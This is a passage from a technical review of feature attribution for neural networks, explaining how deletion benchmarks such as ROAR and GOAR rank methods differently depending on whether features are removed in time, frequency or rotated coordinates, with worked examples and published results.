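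*Learnable Time-Frequency Masks* removes that restriction. Its method, XACT, learns a mask over both time and frequency, using windowed Fourier or wavelet coefficients. Besides matching the original prediction, its objective contains three penalties:

- A sparsity penalty applies when the average mask value exceeds a chosen level.
- A smoothness penalty discourages jumps between neighbouring times and frequencies.
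- An energy penalty discourages selecting coefficients where the signal is almost silent.

XACT uses the combination of sparsity level, sparsity penalty weight and smoothness penalty weight that gave the best insertion AUC on 100 samples, so its later insertion scores are not entirely independent of this tuning.

Masks and attributions measure different things, as f = x₁x₂ at (1, 1) illustrates. In the table, masked-out coefficients become zero, the sampled masks keep each coefficient with probability ½, and the learned mask has a very small penalty λ.

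| Method | Scores for x₁, x₂ | Scores for u, v |
|---|---|---|
| IG | 0.5, 0.5 | 1, 0 |
| Gradient × input | 1, 1 | 2, 0 |
| Sampled masks | 0.5, 0.5 | 1, 0.5 |
| Learned mask | 1, 1 | 1, 0 |

The learned mask keeps both samples, because the product is zero if either one is removed. The mask's values are not shares of the output and need not sum to it. Sampled masks give v a score of 0.5 even though v is zero in this input, since the output stays at 1 in half of the masks that keep v. *Learnable Time-Frequency Masks* likewise reports that FreqRISE does not give exact zeros by itself, and removes FreqRISE's scores at near-silent coefficients in a separate step.

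### Learned features without an exact inverse

The same approach works inside a network. The model can be written as f(x) = h(a), where a is the activation at a hidden layer and h is the part of the network after that layer. A featurizer has an encoder E, which turns the activation into features z = E(a), and a decoder D, which turns features back into an activation. Attributions for z are then computed on h(D(z)).

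Learned features cause no difficulty as long as the decoder is exact. ICA learns its sources from the data and has an exact inverse, as does principal component analysis when it keeps every component. Vielhaben and colleagues suggest using the full set of principal components at hidden layers. They leave approximately invertible maps, such as autoencoders, to future work, and the guarantees given by Kechris and colleagues do not cover these maps.

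Completeness holds if D is differentiable and exactly reproduces the activation for both the input and the baseline, because the gradient passes only through D. A full inverse isn't needed, so there can be more features than activations. For example, adding the components of the trend-and-season decomposition returns the original series, even though many other sets of components have the same sum.

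Extra features make the scores less certain, because more than one decoder can then recover the original exactly. Suppose a single activation a = 1 is stored twice, as z = (1, 1), and h(a) = a. A decoder that returns cz₁ + (1 − c)z₂ is exact for every c, and it gives the two copies scores of c and 1 − c. The same choice arises in *Learnable Time-Frequency Masks*, because the continuous wavelet transform has far more coefficients than the signal has samples. At each frequency there is one equation with one unknown for every scale, and the paper uses the solution given by a standard pseudo-inverse.

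A sparse autoencoder's decoder returns only an approximation â of a. The scores then sum to h(â) minus the baseline output, so they explain the network's output for â, which may differ from its output for a.

The product function outputs 2 at a = (2, 1). If the featurizer keeps only the mean u and drops the difference v, the decoder returns (1.5, 1.5), where the output is 2.25. IG assigns all 2.25 to u, more than the model's actual output. Treating the lost part as one more feature gives it a score of −0.25 and restores the correct total. But this extra feature is whatever the featurizer failed to capture, and it still needs a position in any ranking of features.

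A feature set to zero can also return when the activation is decoded and encoded again. In the example with two copies, if the decoder averages them, setting the second copy to zero leaves z = (1, 0), which decodes to an activation of 0.5. Encoding that activation gives (0.5, 0.5), which restores the removed feature to half its original strength and halves the one that was kept.

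## Why a deletion score depends on the coordinates in which features are removed

Each coordinate system in the previous section can be used both to compute attributions and to remove features in a deletion test. The ranking of two attribution methods can reverse when a benchmark changes only the coordinates in which it removes features, keeping the model, input, baseline and methods fixed. A linear model with two inputs is enough to show how.

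### A reversal worked by hand

Let f(x) = x₁ + 3x₂, with a baseline of zero. At the input (2, 1), the output is 5. The gradient is (1, 3), but method A estimates it as (−3, 1) and method B as (1, 1). Both methods score each coordinate by multiplying its estimated gradient by its input value, and the test removes the coordinate with the highest score.

Let x₁ and x₂ be pixels. A's scores are (−6, 1), so the test removes x₂ and the output falls to 2. B's scores are (2, 1), so the test removes x₁ and the output falls to 3. A wins because its deletion lowers the output more.

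Now rotate the coordinates by 45 degrees, as in the previous section:

z₁ = (x₁ + x₂)/√2, z₂ = (x₁ − x₂)/√2

In the z coordinates, the same function is f = 2√2·z₁ − √2·z₂ and the input is (3/√2, 1/√2), so z₁ contributes 6 to the output and z₂ contributes −1, for a total of 5. A's estimate becomes (−√2, −2√2), and multiplying it by the input gives scores of (−3, −2). B's estimate becomes (√2, 0), which gives scores of (3, 0). The test removes the feature with the higher score. For A, that is z₂, and the output rises to 6. For B, it is z₁, and the output falls to −1, so B does better on the test.

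| Deletion space | Method | Scores | Removed first | Output during deletion | Deletion AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels | A | −6, 1 | x₂ | 5, 2, 0 | 0.45 |
| Pixels | B | 2, 1 | x₁ | 5, 3, 0 | 0.55 |
| Rotated | A | −3, −2 | z₂ | 5, 6, 0 | 0.85 |
| Rotated | B | 3, 0 | z₁ | 5, −1, 0 | 0.15 |

A's estimate is geometrically worse than B's. It is orthogonal to the true gradient, since (−3)·1 + 1·3 = 0, so moving the input along it leaves the output unchanged. B's estimate is within 27 degrees of the true gradient. A wins the pixel deletion test because the test uses only the order of the scores, and A happens to rank x₂ first.

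The true gradient also ranks x₂ first over pixels, with scores of (2, 3), and z₁ first after the rotation, with scores of (6, −1). It therefore ties with A in one space and with B in the other. Neither test penalises the correct attribution, but neither distinguishes it from a wrong one.

This example relies on signed scores. A benchmark that ranks by absolute value would remove the same coordinate for both methods, and they would tie in both spaces. Other examples work whether or not the ranking ignores signs. At the input (1, 2), where f = 7, deletion over pixels leaves outputs of 1 and 6 for the estimates (−1, 1) and (3, 1), respectively, and deletion after the rotation leaves 6 and 1.

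### The counting effect

Two separate things change when a benchmark moves to another deletion space. One is the number of features that share the signal.

When a pure tone completes a whole number of cycles in 100 samples, one of the 51 distinct frequencies (counting zero) holds all of its energy. A single time point holds 1% on average and never more than 2%. In a signal of the same length with a single spike, one time point holds all the energy and no frequency holds more than 2%.

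For example, suppose the model outputs the signal's energy, Σₙ xₙ², and the attribution method always finds the best possible order of removal. The deletion AUCs for a tone whose samples take many different values and for a single spike are then approximately as follows.

| Signal | Removing time points | Removing frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| Pure tone | 0.30 | 0.01 |
| Single spike | 0.005 | 0.49 |

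A random order would average 0.5 in all four cases. The method ranks features perfectly in each case, so the differences come entirely from the signal and the deletion space. On a dataset of steady tones, a frequency method would beat a time method by a wide margin even if both ranked their features perfectly.

This pattern holds beyond the two extreme signals. *Uncertainty Principles on Finite Abelian Groups* (2023) credits Donoho and Stark with a theorem that, for a non-zero signal of N samples, the number of non-zero time points multiplied by the number of non-zero Fourier coefficients is at least N. A signal with few non-zero values in one space therefore needs more in the other. With 100 samples, for example, a signal that is non-zero at only 5 time points needs at least 20 non-zero complex coefficients. A train of 10 evenly spaced spikes has 10 non-zero coefficients, which meets the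 limit exactly.

*Quantitative Robust Uncertainty Principles and Optimally Sparse Decompositions* covers more than one pair of bases and describes time points and frequencies as maximally incoherent, meaning that no wave resembles any single spike. Fine wavelets do resemble spikes, so a few features can represent a brief click in both time and wavelet coordinates.

*Covariance Eigenspace Provides Latent Attribution of Longitudinal Effects in Brain Age Gap* (Scheffel and Sihag, 2026) shows the counting effect in a trained network that predicts a person's age from the thickness of the cortex in 68 regions. The brain age gap is the predicted age minus the expected age. Among 464 people with mild cognitive impairment, this gap grew 0.375 years per year faster in those with amyloid deposits than in those without. Scheffel and Sihag used IG to attribute this difference first to the 68 regions and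 then to the 68 eigenvectors of the covariance matrix, each of which is a pattern of thickness across the whole cortex.

The leading eigenvector received 83.2% of the difference, while no region received more than 7.7%. Both sets of scores add up to the same total, but the eigenvector scores are not sums of selected regional scores, because IG multiplies a displacement by an average slope and the rotation acts on both before they are multiplied.

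Removing the leading eigenvector from every scan reduced the difference by 83%, from 0.375 to 0.062. Scheffel and Sihag did not test removing a region, but the IG scores suggest that removing the top region would reduce the difference by about 8%. Both steps remove one feature out of 68. A deletion curve over eigenvectors would therefore look far better than one over regions, even though IG explains the same effect in the same network in both cases.

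This result probably arises partly because the network's layers filter the input along these eigenvectors. The leading eigenvector receives 83.2% of the effect but explains only 32.5% of the variance in the training scans. An analyst might reasonably prefer the eigenvector explanation because it is short and matches the way the network computes. But the deletion score alone cannot justify that preference, because the tone and the spike produce equally large gaps with no difference in explanation quality.

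### The direction effect

The reversal between A and B happens because the test can move the input only along the axes of the basis it uses. The number of features does not explain the reversal, since both spaces have two and the test removes one at a time.

Removing one pixel from the input (2, 1) gives (0, 1) or (2, 0). Removing one rotated coordinate gives (0.5, −0.5) or (1.5, 1.5). Apart from the intact input and the empty one, the two tests query the model at different points.

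For a linear model f(x) = w·x, the size of the effect has a simple formula. Removing the coordinate along a unit vector e lowers the output by

(w·e)(x·e)

In the example, w = (1, 3) and x = (2, 1). If e makes an angle θ with the x₁ axis, the fall in output is approximately

2.5 + 3.54·cos(2θ − 98°)

The formula gives falls in the output of 2 and 3 for the two pixels, and 6 and −1 for the rotated coordinates. Over all rotations, the fall ranges from −1.04 to 6.04 regardless of the attribution method, so removing half the features can raise the output or push it below the baseline.

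The same dependence affects methods based on Shapley values. Sarpong and Commey define a value function v(S) as the output when only the features in the set S are present. In the example, v is 2 with only x₁ present and 3 with only x₂. After the rotation, it is 6 with only z₁ and −1 with only z₂. Only the values for the empty set and the full set stay the same, so the output without a given feature is undefined until someone has chosen the other features.

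In the energy example, rescaling each space's scores relative to those of a random and a perfect order would remove the counting effect. It would not remove the effect of direction on A and B, which needs a different remedy. If the best order in a space scores 1 and the worst scores 0, A scores 1 over pixels and 0 after the rotation, and B does the opposite.

### Moving the input along the attribution vector

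One response to the direction effect is to move the input in the direction opposite to the attribution map instead of removing coordinates. This is possible because the map has as many entries as the input, so it can be treated as a vector in input space. In the example, moving the input one unit against A's estimate leaves the output at 5, while moving it one unit against B's lowers the output by 2.83. The results are the same in the rotated coordinates because a rotation preserves lengths and angles.

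*Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)*, a workshop paper by Park, Seo and colleagues (2024), presents a benchmark built on this idea in response to remove-and-retrain (ROAR). ROAR deletes the top-scored pixels from every image in a dataset, trains a new network on the result and measures how far accuracy falls. Park and colleagues describe two pitfalls of ROAR, using a dataset with one example from each of two classes. They assume that a network can tell the examples apart if they differ by more than a small ε in at least one coordinate.

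The first pitfall they identify is that ROAR depends on the coordinates, which is another case of the counting effect. Suppose the two examples differ in many pixels, and the attribution method correctly returns the vector of differences. Accuracy falls only when ROAR has removed every one of those pixels. If we rotate the coordinates so that the whole difference lies along one axis, removing that one coordinate is enough to lower accuracy.

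Their second pitfall is that ROAR ignores differences between attribution vectors on the pixels that matter. Suppose the two examples differ by (1, 2, ε). One method returns (1, 2, 0), which points almost exactly along the difference, and another returns (2, 1, 0). Accuracy falls after two removals for both methods, so they receive the same score.

The second pitfall comes more from retraining than from pixels. Without retraining, the output of a network such as f(x) = x₁ + 2x₂ would change differently if x₂ were removed first than if x₁ were, so an ordinary deletion test would distinguish the two methods. A retrained network can learn to rely on whichever informative pixel is left. But the coordinate dependence affects tests both with and without retraining.

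GOAR replaces pixel removal with the following procedure.

1. Compute the attribution vector vᵢ for each example xᵢ.
2. Shift the example to xᵢ − vᵢ, with vᵢ scaled to a chosen length.
3. Add a little noise to the shifted example and clean it with a diffusion model, a generative network trained to remove noise. This is meant to return the example to the range of realistic data.
4. Train a new network on the shifted examples and count the errors.
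5. Repeat with longer shifts, keeping a cumulative count of the examples misclassified so far.

The count is cumulative because a long shift can move an example past the region where the classes overlap. The new network can then separate the classes again, even though a shorter shift had already removed the information. Under ordinary accuracy, the attribution method would then score worse despite having found the right direction.

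### What the GOAR experiments show

The first experiment uses points with 64 coordinates. One class is centred on (1, …, 1) and the other on (−1, …, −1), with a variance of 0.3 in every coordinate. The gradient of a network trained on these data is parallel to the line between the centres. Park and colleagues mix this gradient v with a random direction w,

v_λ = λv + (1 − λ)w

and check whether each benchmark notices the added noise. GOAR does, because errors rise faster and further when v_λ is close to the true direction. ROAR gives the same result at every noise level. So does remove-and-debias (ROAD), which fills removed pixels by noisy interpolation instead of a constant.

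The experiment is a hard case for pixel removal. Each coordinate alone separates the two classes with about 97% accuracy, because the centres are 1.8 standard deviations from the midpoint, and any four of the 64 coordinates give more than 99.9%. A retrained network will therefore stay accurate until almost all the coordinates are removed, whatever the order. All 64 are also equally informative, so there is no correct ranking for ROAR to detect. The result shows that ROAR cannot be used to evaluate the direction of a vector, which matters only to someone who wants a direction rather than a ranking.

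The second experiment uses tabular data and simple models, such as logistic regression, whose important features are known. OpenXAI, an existing benchmark, scores an attribution by its agreement with those features. Park and colleagues measured the correlation between this agreement and the performance drop under each removal benchmark, including Eval-X, a variant of ROAR that trains one network on randomly masked inputs. The table shows two of the six OpenXAI measures. Feature agreement is the overlap between the top features in the attribution and the ground truth, and rank correlation compares their full rankings.

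| Dataset | OpenXAI measure | GOAR | ROAR | Eval-X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | Feature agreement | +0.97 | −0.75 | −0.48 |
| Adult | Rank correlation | +0.93 | −0.84 | −0.34 |
| Heloc | Feature agreement | +0.95 | −0.63 | −0.52 |
| Heloc | Rank correlation | +0.82 | −0.80 | −0.26 |
| Synthetic | Feature agreement | +0.66 | −0.87 | −0.24 |
| Synthetic | Rank correlation | +0.53 | −0.92 | −0.09 |

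ROAR's correlation is negative for all six measures on all three datasets. GOAR's is between +0.53 and +1.00, except for sign agreement on the Adult dataset, where it is +0.15.

These numbers are striking, but they depend partly on the choice of ground truth. For a logistic regression with coefficients w, the obvious ground truth is w, and the gradient reproduces w up to a positive factor. Gradient times input and IG from zero return wᵢxᵢ on a linear score. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) treats both as natural attributions for a linear model, wᵢ as the global one and wᵢxᵢ as the local one. Using w as the ground truth therefore favors pure gradient methods.

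GOAR also gives gradient methods an advantage, because among shifts of a fixed length, one along the gradient changes a linear score the most. On the real datasets, Park and colleagues found that the gradient and its smoothed version, SmoothGrad, consistently scored best. The comparison covers at most seven methods, including a random control, so the difference between gradient methods and the rest could alone produce much of the correlation. ROAR's negative values may partly reflect the same difference, since setting a feature to zero in a linear model changes the score by wᵢxᵢ. Repeating the comparison with wᵢxᵢ as the ground truth would be a useful check.

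Park and colleagues also ran the benchmarks on three image datasets (MNIST, FashionMNIST and CIFAR10) and three small tabular ones. On images, ROAR and ROAD barely separated the methods, and both scored every method below random vectors. GOAR separated the methods clearly. But these datasets have no known ground truth, so clear separation does not show that GOAR ranks the methods correctly.

The ablation, which removes the diffusion step, is more informative. Without that step, GOAR fails in the same way as ROAR and ROAD, barely separating the attribution methods and placing all of them below random. The retrained networks' gradients show grid-like patterns that are absent from the original network's. Park and colleagues conclude that the retrained networks had learned to predict the class from traces of the subtracted vector. Changing the direction of the perturbation is therefore not enough,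 and GOAR's image results depend as much on the diffusion model as on the geometry.

Projecting all of CIFAR10 with the diffusion model takes three to four minutes on one graphics card, and GOAR repeats this for every method and shift length. Park and colleagues acknowledge that the model may also fail to remove unrealistic changes at low frequencies. An attribution map with smooth errors may therefore leave more traces in the data than one with fine-grained errors.

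### How far the invariance goes

The assessment in the GOAR paper is invariant to rotations, under some conditions, but not to changes of scale, although the paper's full title describes it as coordinate-invariant.

Subtracting a gradient from an input treats the gradient as a displacement, but a gradient is a list of slopes. Slopes have units of output per unit of input, while a displacement has units of input. Converting one to the other requires a metric, which is a rule for measuring lengths and angles. *A Geometric Theory for Nonequilibrium Transformer Dynamics* (2026) gives the standard definition, in which a function has a gradient vector only relative to a chosen metric. GOAR uses the Euclidean metric on the pixels.

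Suppose a model computes f(x) = x₁ + 3x₂, where x₂ is a length in metres. Its gradient is (1, 3), so subtracting the gradient from the input lowers x₁ by 1 and x₂ by 3 metres. If the length is recorded in decimetres instead, as y₂ = 10x₂, the same model becomes f = x₁ + 0.3y₂, with gradient (1, 0.3). Subtracting this gradient lowers x₁ by 1 and y₂ by 0.3 decimetres, which is 0.03 metres. The model and the input are the same, but changing the units turns a shift mostly along x₂ into one almost entirely along x₁.

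In general, let new coordinates be x′ = Ax for an invertible matrix A. A displacement d becomes Ad, but the gradient g becomes A⁻ᵀg, where A⁻ᵀ is the inverse of the transpose. The two shifts agree for every g only if

A = A⁻ᵀ, or equivalently AᵀA = I

Only rotation and reflection matrices satisfy this condition. Stretching all coordinates equally preserves the direction of the shift but not its length, and stretching them unequally changes both. The diffusion step has a similar limit because it adds noise of the same size to every coordinate, and whether two sizes are the same depends on the units of the coordinates.

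This matters less for images, where all pixels share one scale, than for tabular data, where age and income have no common unit, or for transforms that rescale their coefficients. An orthonormal Fourier transform counts as a rotation, but it no longer does if each frequency is then divided by its typical strength.

Gradient times input, by contrast, does not change when a feature is rescaled. Changing metres to decimetres multiplies the value by 10 and divides the slope by 10. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) lists a property of this kind as an axiom. For example, an attribution to temperature should not depend on whether the model receives Celsius or Fahrenheit. That change also moves the zero point, so gradient times input fails the full axiom, while IG satisfies it if the baseline is converted too. The axiom covers changes to one feature at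 a time but not rotations, which do change these scores.

GOAR keeps neither kind of invariance when it uses gradient times input as a displacement. In the opening example, B's pixel scores are (2, 1), so GOAR would shift the input along (2, 1). B's rotated scores are (3, 0), which would shift it along (1, 1) in pixels, 18 degrees away. Four of the six methods in the GOAR comparison multiply slopes by the input's distance from a baseline, at least on a linear model. For these four, rotation invariance holds only if everyone computes the scores in pixels and then rotates the resulting vector. For the other two, the gradient and SmoothGrad, it holds without that condition.

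A different metric could extend the invariance. One candidate comes from the data. If C is the covariance matrix of the inputs, then shifting along Cg instead of g gives the same displacement in any linear coordinates, because the new covariance is ACAᵀ and

(ACAᵀ)(A⁻ᵀg) = ACg

This is equivalent to first whitening the data so that every direction has the same variance. *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) uses the same fact for hidden activations and shows that, after whitening, any invertible linear change of coordinates reduces to a rotation. GOAR does not include this step. Whitening makes the shift depend on the dataset used to compute C, and the shift tends towards directions in which the data vary most.

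*Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) derives another candidate from the model, measuring distance by how much the output changes. Its metric is G = JᵀJ, where J is the row of slopes. The resulting distances don't depend on the choice of coordinates, but for a single output, every direction that leaves the output unchanged has zero length. The paper suggests adding a small multiple of the identity matrix, εI, to obtain a proper metric. This makes distances depend on units again, because an identity matrix defined in metres is no longer the identity after conversion to decimetres.

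Full invariance would also limit what a benchmark could compare. The gradient over time points and the gradient over orthonormal frequencies are the same vector in different coordinates, so GOAR must give them the same score. GOAR can therefore compare methods without depending on the choice between time and frequency, but it cannot be used to determine which of the two gives a better explanation.

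Park and colleagues concede that removing pixels is acceptable if the aim is to rank individual pixels by importance rather than to find meaningful directions in the data. Most users of heatmaps want such a ranking. The same reasoning supports removing frequencies to test a ranking of frequencies. It does not support comparing a pixel ranking with a frequency ranking, and Park and colleagues maintain that retraining on pixel-deleted images still hides differences between methods.

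### When invariance and deletion disagree

Coordinates also matter at a network's output. In *Attribution Through the Decoder*, Bin Zaqy and Bent (2026) study networks that predict directions, such as where a person is looking. The network outputs a vector, and a fixed decoder keeps its direction and discards its length. Attribution methods usually explain the raw vector, often through the sum of its coordinates, so they can credit inputs that affect only the length.

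Suppose a network with inputs a and b outputs the vector eᵇ(sin a, cos a). The decoded angle is a, so b has no effect on it. But the sum of the vector's coordinates is eᵇ(sin a + cos a), and its partial derivatives with respect to a and b are both 1 at a = b = 0. An attribution based on this sum therefore gives b as much credit as a, even though b is irrelevant to the angle. Bin Zaqy and Bent prove that rescaling the output by a factor like eᵇ leaves a target's gradient unchanged only if the target does not change, to first order, when the output vector gets longer or shorter. They meet this condition by differentiating through the decoder.

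On synthetic images where half of each picture affects only the length, the usual approach placed up to 72% of its attribution on the irrelevant half, while the invariant, decoder-aware version placed at most 0.04% there. We know the right answer here from how the network was built, so the invariant version is clearly better in this test.

Deletion tests on real images gave less uniform results. Bin Zaqy and Bent set the top-ranked pixels to zero and measured how far the decoded prediction moved, with a larger movement indicating a better ranking. For gaze, removing the top 10% of pixels moved the prediction by 6.50 degrees with the decoder-aware version of Grad-CAM and 4.52 degrees with the usual one. The advantage disappeared when a high fraction of the pixels was removed.

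For object orientation, the comparison covered three ways of choosing what to explain. Summing the raw coordinates gave an average movement of 48.9 degrees. Summing after the decoder, which is invariant but still reduces the prediction to one number, gave 49.2 degrees. Keeping all the directions in which the orientation can change gave 63.0 degrees. Invariance alone had no detectable benefit, and the gain came from keeping information that a single sum discards.

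In a third task, predicting the time of day from photographs of plants, the two criteria conflicted. Bin Zaqy and Bent ran Grad-CAM on 100 images with six targets, using one trained network. The two invariant targets moved the prediction least, by about 1.65 hours each. The other four moved it by 1.98 to 2.95 hours, and the best of them was the raw cosine coordinate alone. In a comparison on 767 images, the invariant version did better than the coordinate sum on two of four networks and worse on the other two.

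Bin Zaqy and Bent argue that only independent ground truth could show that the deletion test itself is at fault, and in their study only the synthetic tasks provide it. They do not conclude that the test is wrong, because an invariant map can score worse for other reasons. Invariance concerns infinitesimal changes, while deletion makes large ones, so the map can lose because of saturation, interactions between pixels or artefacts of the black replacement. A map built for a raw coordinate can also find pixels that affect the length and the direction together. In the opening example, the formula for f provides the ground truth. Without it, the pixel test and the rotated test would still disagree about A and B, and we could not tell from either score that A's estimate is orthogonal to the true gradient.

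## How method rankings change with the deletion space in published experiments

The rankings of established attribution methods also change with the deletion space. Vielhaben and colleagues ran four methods on a network that recognises spoken digits and tested each in time, frequency and time-frequency coordinates. On the insertion test, the plain gradient did better than IG in time but much worse in frequency.

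### Four methods in three spaces

The recordings come from AudioMNIST, in which 60 speakers say the English digits zero to nine. The network takes the raw waveform of 8,000 samples and is 96% accurate. Vielhaben and colleagues computed LRP, IG, gradient times input and sensitivity maps in the time domain, then used a virtual inspection layer to obtain maps in the frequency and time-frequency domains. For the time-frequency maps, they used ten rectangular windows placed end to end.

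They replaced deleted values with zero and started insertion from silence. They recorded the network's probability for the correct digit after each step, and tested each map only in the coordinates they had computed it in.

The horizontal axis is the share of features changed, where 100% means 8,000 time points, 4,000 frequencies or 40,000 time-frequency coefficients. The AUCs are areas under curves plotted on a square-root axis, which gives more weight to the early steps. The first 1% of features takes up 10% of the axis, and the first 25% takes up half.

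| Method | Insertion, time | Insertion, frequency | Insertion, time-freq. | Deletion, time | Deletion, frequency | Deletion, time-freq. |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP | 0.73 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| IG | 0.34 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.31 |
| Gradient × input | 0.32 | 0.51 | 0.58 | 0.37 | 0.38 | 0.33 |
| Sensitivity | 0.51 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.41 | 0.59 | 0.59 |

LRP has the best insertion AUC in time, frequency and time-frequency, but the order below it changes. In time, sensitivity (0.51) beats IG (0.34) and gradient times input (0.32). In frequency, sensitivity (0.36) falls below both IG (0.60) and gradient times input (0.51). LRP's lead over IG also shrinks from 0.39 in time to 0.06 in frequency and 0.02 in time-frequency, so testing only in time would hide how close the two methods are in the other spaces.

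On the deletion test, LRP ranks first in both time and frequency, followed by IG, gradient times input and sensitivity. The only change in time-frequency is that LRP and IG tie. The gaps between methods do change, with sensitivity trailing gradient times input by 0.04 in time and 0.21 in frequency.

The text of the March 2023 preprint gives this order for all three spaces and both tests, but in its table sensitivity comes second for insertion in time. The paper does not discuss this exception, and the cause is unclear.

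Sensitivity falls from 0.51 to 0.36 because the test ranks and adds different features in each space. It uses the same gradient in both spaces, only rewritten in other coordinates, so a different gradient cannot be the cause. IG also uses the same average slopes in both spaces, but it gains 0.26.

### Which space the digit network relies on

Vielhaben and colleagues also asked which space is most informative to the model. The space with the best insertion AUC depends on the attribution method. LRP and sensitivity score best in time, while IG and gradient times input score best in time-frequency.

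Vielhaben and colleagues warn against using these AUCs to compare spaces, because setting features to zero produces signals unlike the training data, and the resulting artefacts may differ between spaces. They do draw some support from the steep change in probability at the start of the frequency and time-frequency curves, where they expect the fewest artefacts.

Their main evidence is the complexity of the maps, measured as Shannon entropy, which is low when a few features receive most of the relevance. For LRP, the entropy is 6.00 in frequency, 6.69 in time and 7.26 in time-frequency, and they conclude that frequency is the most informative space. They note that the maps look different, with distinct peaks in time-frequency and a fairly even spread in time. They suspect that spectral leakage from the rectangular windows raises the time-frequency entropy.

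The number of features is another likely reason. An even map over M features has an entropy of ln M, which is 8.29 for 4,000 frequencies, 8.99 for 8,000 time points and 10.60 for 40,000 time-frequency coefficients. LRP's entropies match those of an even spread over about 400 frequencies, 800 time points and 1,400 time-frequency coefficients, or 10%, 10% and 4% of the available features. Measured as a share of available features, the frequency map is no more concentrated than the time map, and the time-frequency map is the most concentrated, which is consistent with how it looks.

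The time-frequency columns of the table are also problematic because the method computes 4,000 frequencies for each 800-sample window, which has only about 400 distinct ones. The paper explains that sensitivity has identical AUCs in frequency and time-frequency because the inverse transform uses the same weights for every window. The complexity scores fit this explanation. Ten identical copies of a map should have an entropy ln 10 = 2.30 higher than a single copy, and sensitivity's complexity rises by that amount, from 7.66 to 9.96.

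The inverse transform uses the same weights for every window, so each coefficient controls a wave that runs through the whole recording. If the deletion test used this transform, removing a coefficient from one window also changed the signal outside that window. The time-frequency scores may therefore not measure the removal of local features.

### Three designs for comparing across spaces

Published comparisons use three designs, which support different conclusions.

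A comparison can test each method in its own space, where the method scores the features it was built for and the test removes those features. With a random order in the same space as a control, this can show that a ranking is better than chance. It can also show which combination of method and space changes the output with the smallest share of features, but it cannot separate the method's contribution from the space's. In the AudioMNIST table, IG has an insertion AUC of 0.67 in time-frequency, and LRP has 0.66 in frequency. A study that reported only those two numbers would rank IG higher, although LRP beats IG on insertion in every space.

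Testing all methods in one space removes the same kind of feature for each, so differences in score come from how the methods rank those features. The test can show which method ranks them best, but sensitivity's rank changes between spaces, so the result may not hold in another space. Using one space may also favour methods designed for it, because the other methods' scores must first be converted.

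The AudioMNIST experiment tests every method in every space, so it can show whether the ranking of methods stays the same when the space changes. On insertion, LRP stays first across the spaces, but sensitivity does not stay second. The experiment cannot show which space gives the better explanation, because scores in different spaces measure different interventions.

In the AudioMNIST experiment, the explanation space and the deletion space also always change together, so the results mix the effect of changing the attribution scores with the effect of changing what is deleted. Separating the two effects would require testing one set of attributions in several deletion spaces.

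### Cross-domain IG on the FreqRISE benchmark

Kechris and colleagues ran Cross-domain IG on a benchmark from the FreqRISE paper. The benchmark also uses AudioMNIST and has two tasks, recognising the digit and recognising the speaker's sex. Lower faithfulness scores are better.

| Method | Digit, frequency | Digit, time-freq. | Sex, frequency | Sex, time-freq. |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FreqRISE | 0.160 | 0.104 | 0.416 | 0.423 |
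| LRP | 0.205 | 0.214 | 0.431 | 0.420 |
| IG | 0.252 | 0.197 | 0.428 | 0.389 |
| Cross-domain IG | 0.190 | 0.099 | 0.446 | 0.429 |

This part of the benchmark tests every method in both the frequency and time-frequency spaces, and the ranking changes again. On the digit task, Cross-domain IG moves from second in frequency to first in time-frequency, and LRP drops from third to last. On the task of predicting the speaker's sex, the same change of space moves IG from second to first and FreqRISE from first to third.

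The changes of order in this table are much less reliable than those in Vielhaben and colleagues' experiment, where one team ran every method. As explained earlier, IG and Cross-domain IG should agree in frequency, and they probably differ only because Kechris and colleagues copied the other methods' scores from the FreqRISE paper. They should also agree in time-frequency if the windows match, because the windowed transform is linear too. In the table they differ by 0.062 and 0.098 on digits, and by 0.018 and 0.040 in the opposite direction on the speaker's sex. Many of the gaps between methods that really are different are smaller than 0.098, including the 0.005 that puts Cross-domain IG ahead of FreqRISE on digits.

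Kechris and colleagues also tested Cross-domain IG on Haar wavelet coefficients and on the cepstrum. They report no scores for other methods in those two spaces, so these results compare spaces for a single method. The cepstrum scored best on digits, at 0.097, and time-frequency scored best on the speaker's sex, at 0.429. They take this as evidence that the right explanation space depends on the task. On digits, however, the cepstrum leads time-frequency by only 0.002. The comparison also assumes that removing a given share of cepstral coefficients is as severe as removing the same share of time-frequency coefficients.

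The wavelet space has the worst faithfulness of the four spaces on both tasks (0.254 and 0.603) but by far the lowest complexity. On digits, its complexity is 1.3, compared with 4.2 to 6.3 in the other spaces. Choosing the space with the lowest complexity would therefore mean choosing the least faithful one.

A second comparison tests the Fourier and cepstral versions against TIMEX++ and TIMING, which both score time points. It uses cumulative prediction difference, which adds up the changes in the prediction as features are removed, so higher is better. The table gives the results for five datasets, with removed features replaced by averages.

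| Method | PAM | Boiler | Epilepsy | Wafer | Freezer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TIMEX++ | 0.06 | 0.12 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.22 |
| TIMING | 0.46 | 1.26 | 0.06 | 0.67 | 0.41 |
| Cross-domain IG, Fourier | 0.21 | 1.23 | 0.14 | 0.77 | 0.25 |
| Cross-domain IG, cepstrum | 1.18 | 1.25 | 0.80 | 0.24 | 0.65 |

The cepstral version leads clearly on PAM and Epilepsy, and the Fourier version leads on Wafer. The paper's description of this test does not specify the deletion space for these two versions. If each method's own features were removed, the methods were compared in different spaces, and a large score may reflect a severe removal. Because the cepstrum uses a logarithm, zeroing one coefficient rescales many frequencies at once, which could change the prediction a lot even if the ranking is poor. A row for randomly ordered cepstral coefficients would show how much of the 1.18 comes from the ranking.

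### Heart rates and seizures

Kechris and colleagues included a random control in two smaller tests, one of which uses the heart-rate network described earlier. They removed the highest-scored features (deletion) or kept only those (insertion), and measured how far the estimate moved from the original. The table shows the average change in beats per minute across 15 people. Better attributions produce a larger change under deletion and a smaller one under insertion.

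| Ranking | Delete 3.125% | Delete 25% | Delete 50% | Keep 3.125% | Keep 25% | Keep 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IG over frequencies | 66.4 | 133.6 | 127.1 | 38.0 | 20.1 | 9.9 |
| IG over time points | 10.1 | 50.9 | 104.8 | 94.6 | 57.3 | 58.6 |
| Random frequencies | 8.5 | 37.0 | 68.3 | 123.7 | 100.4 | 66.7 |

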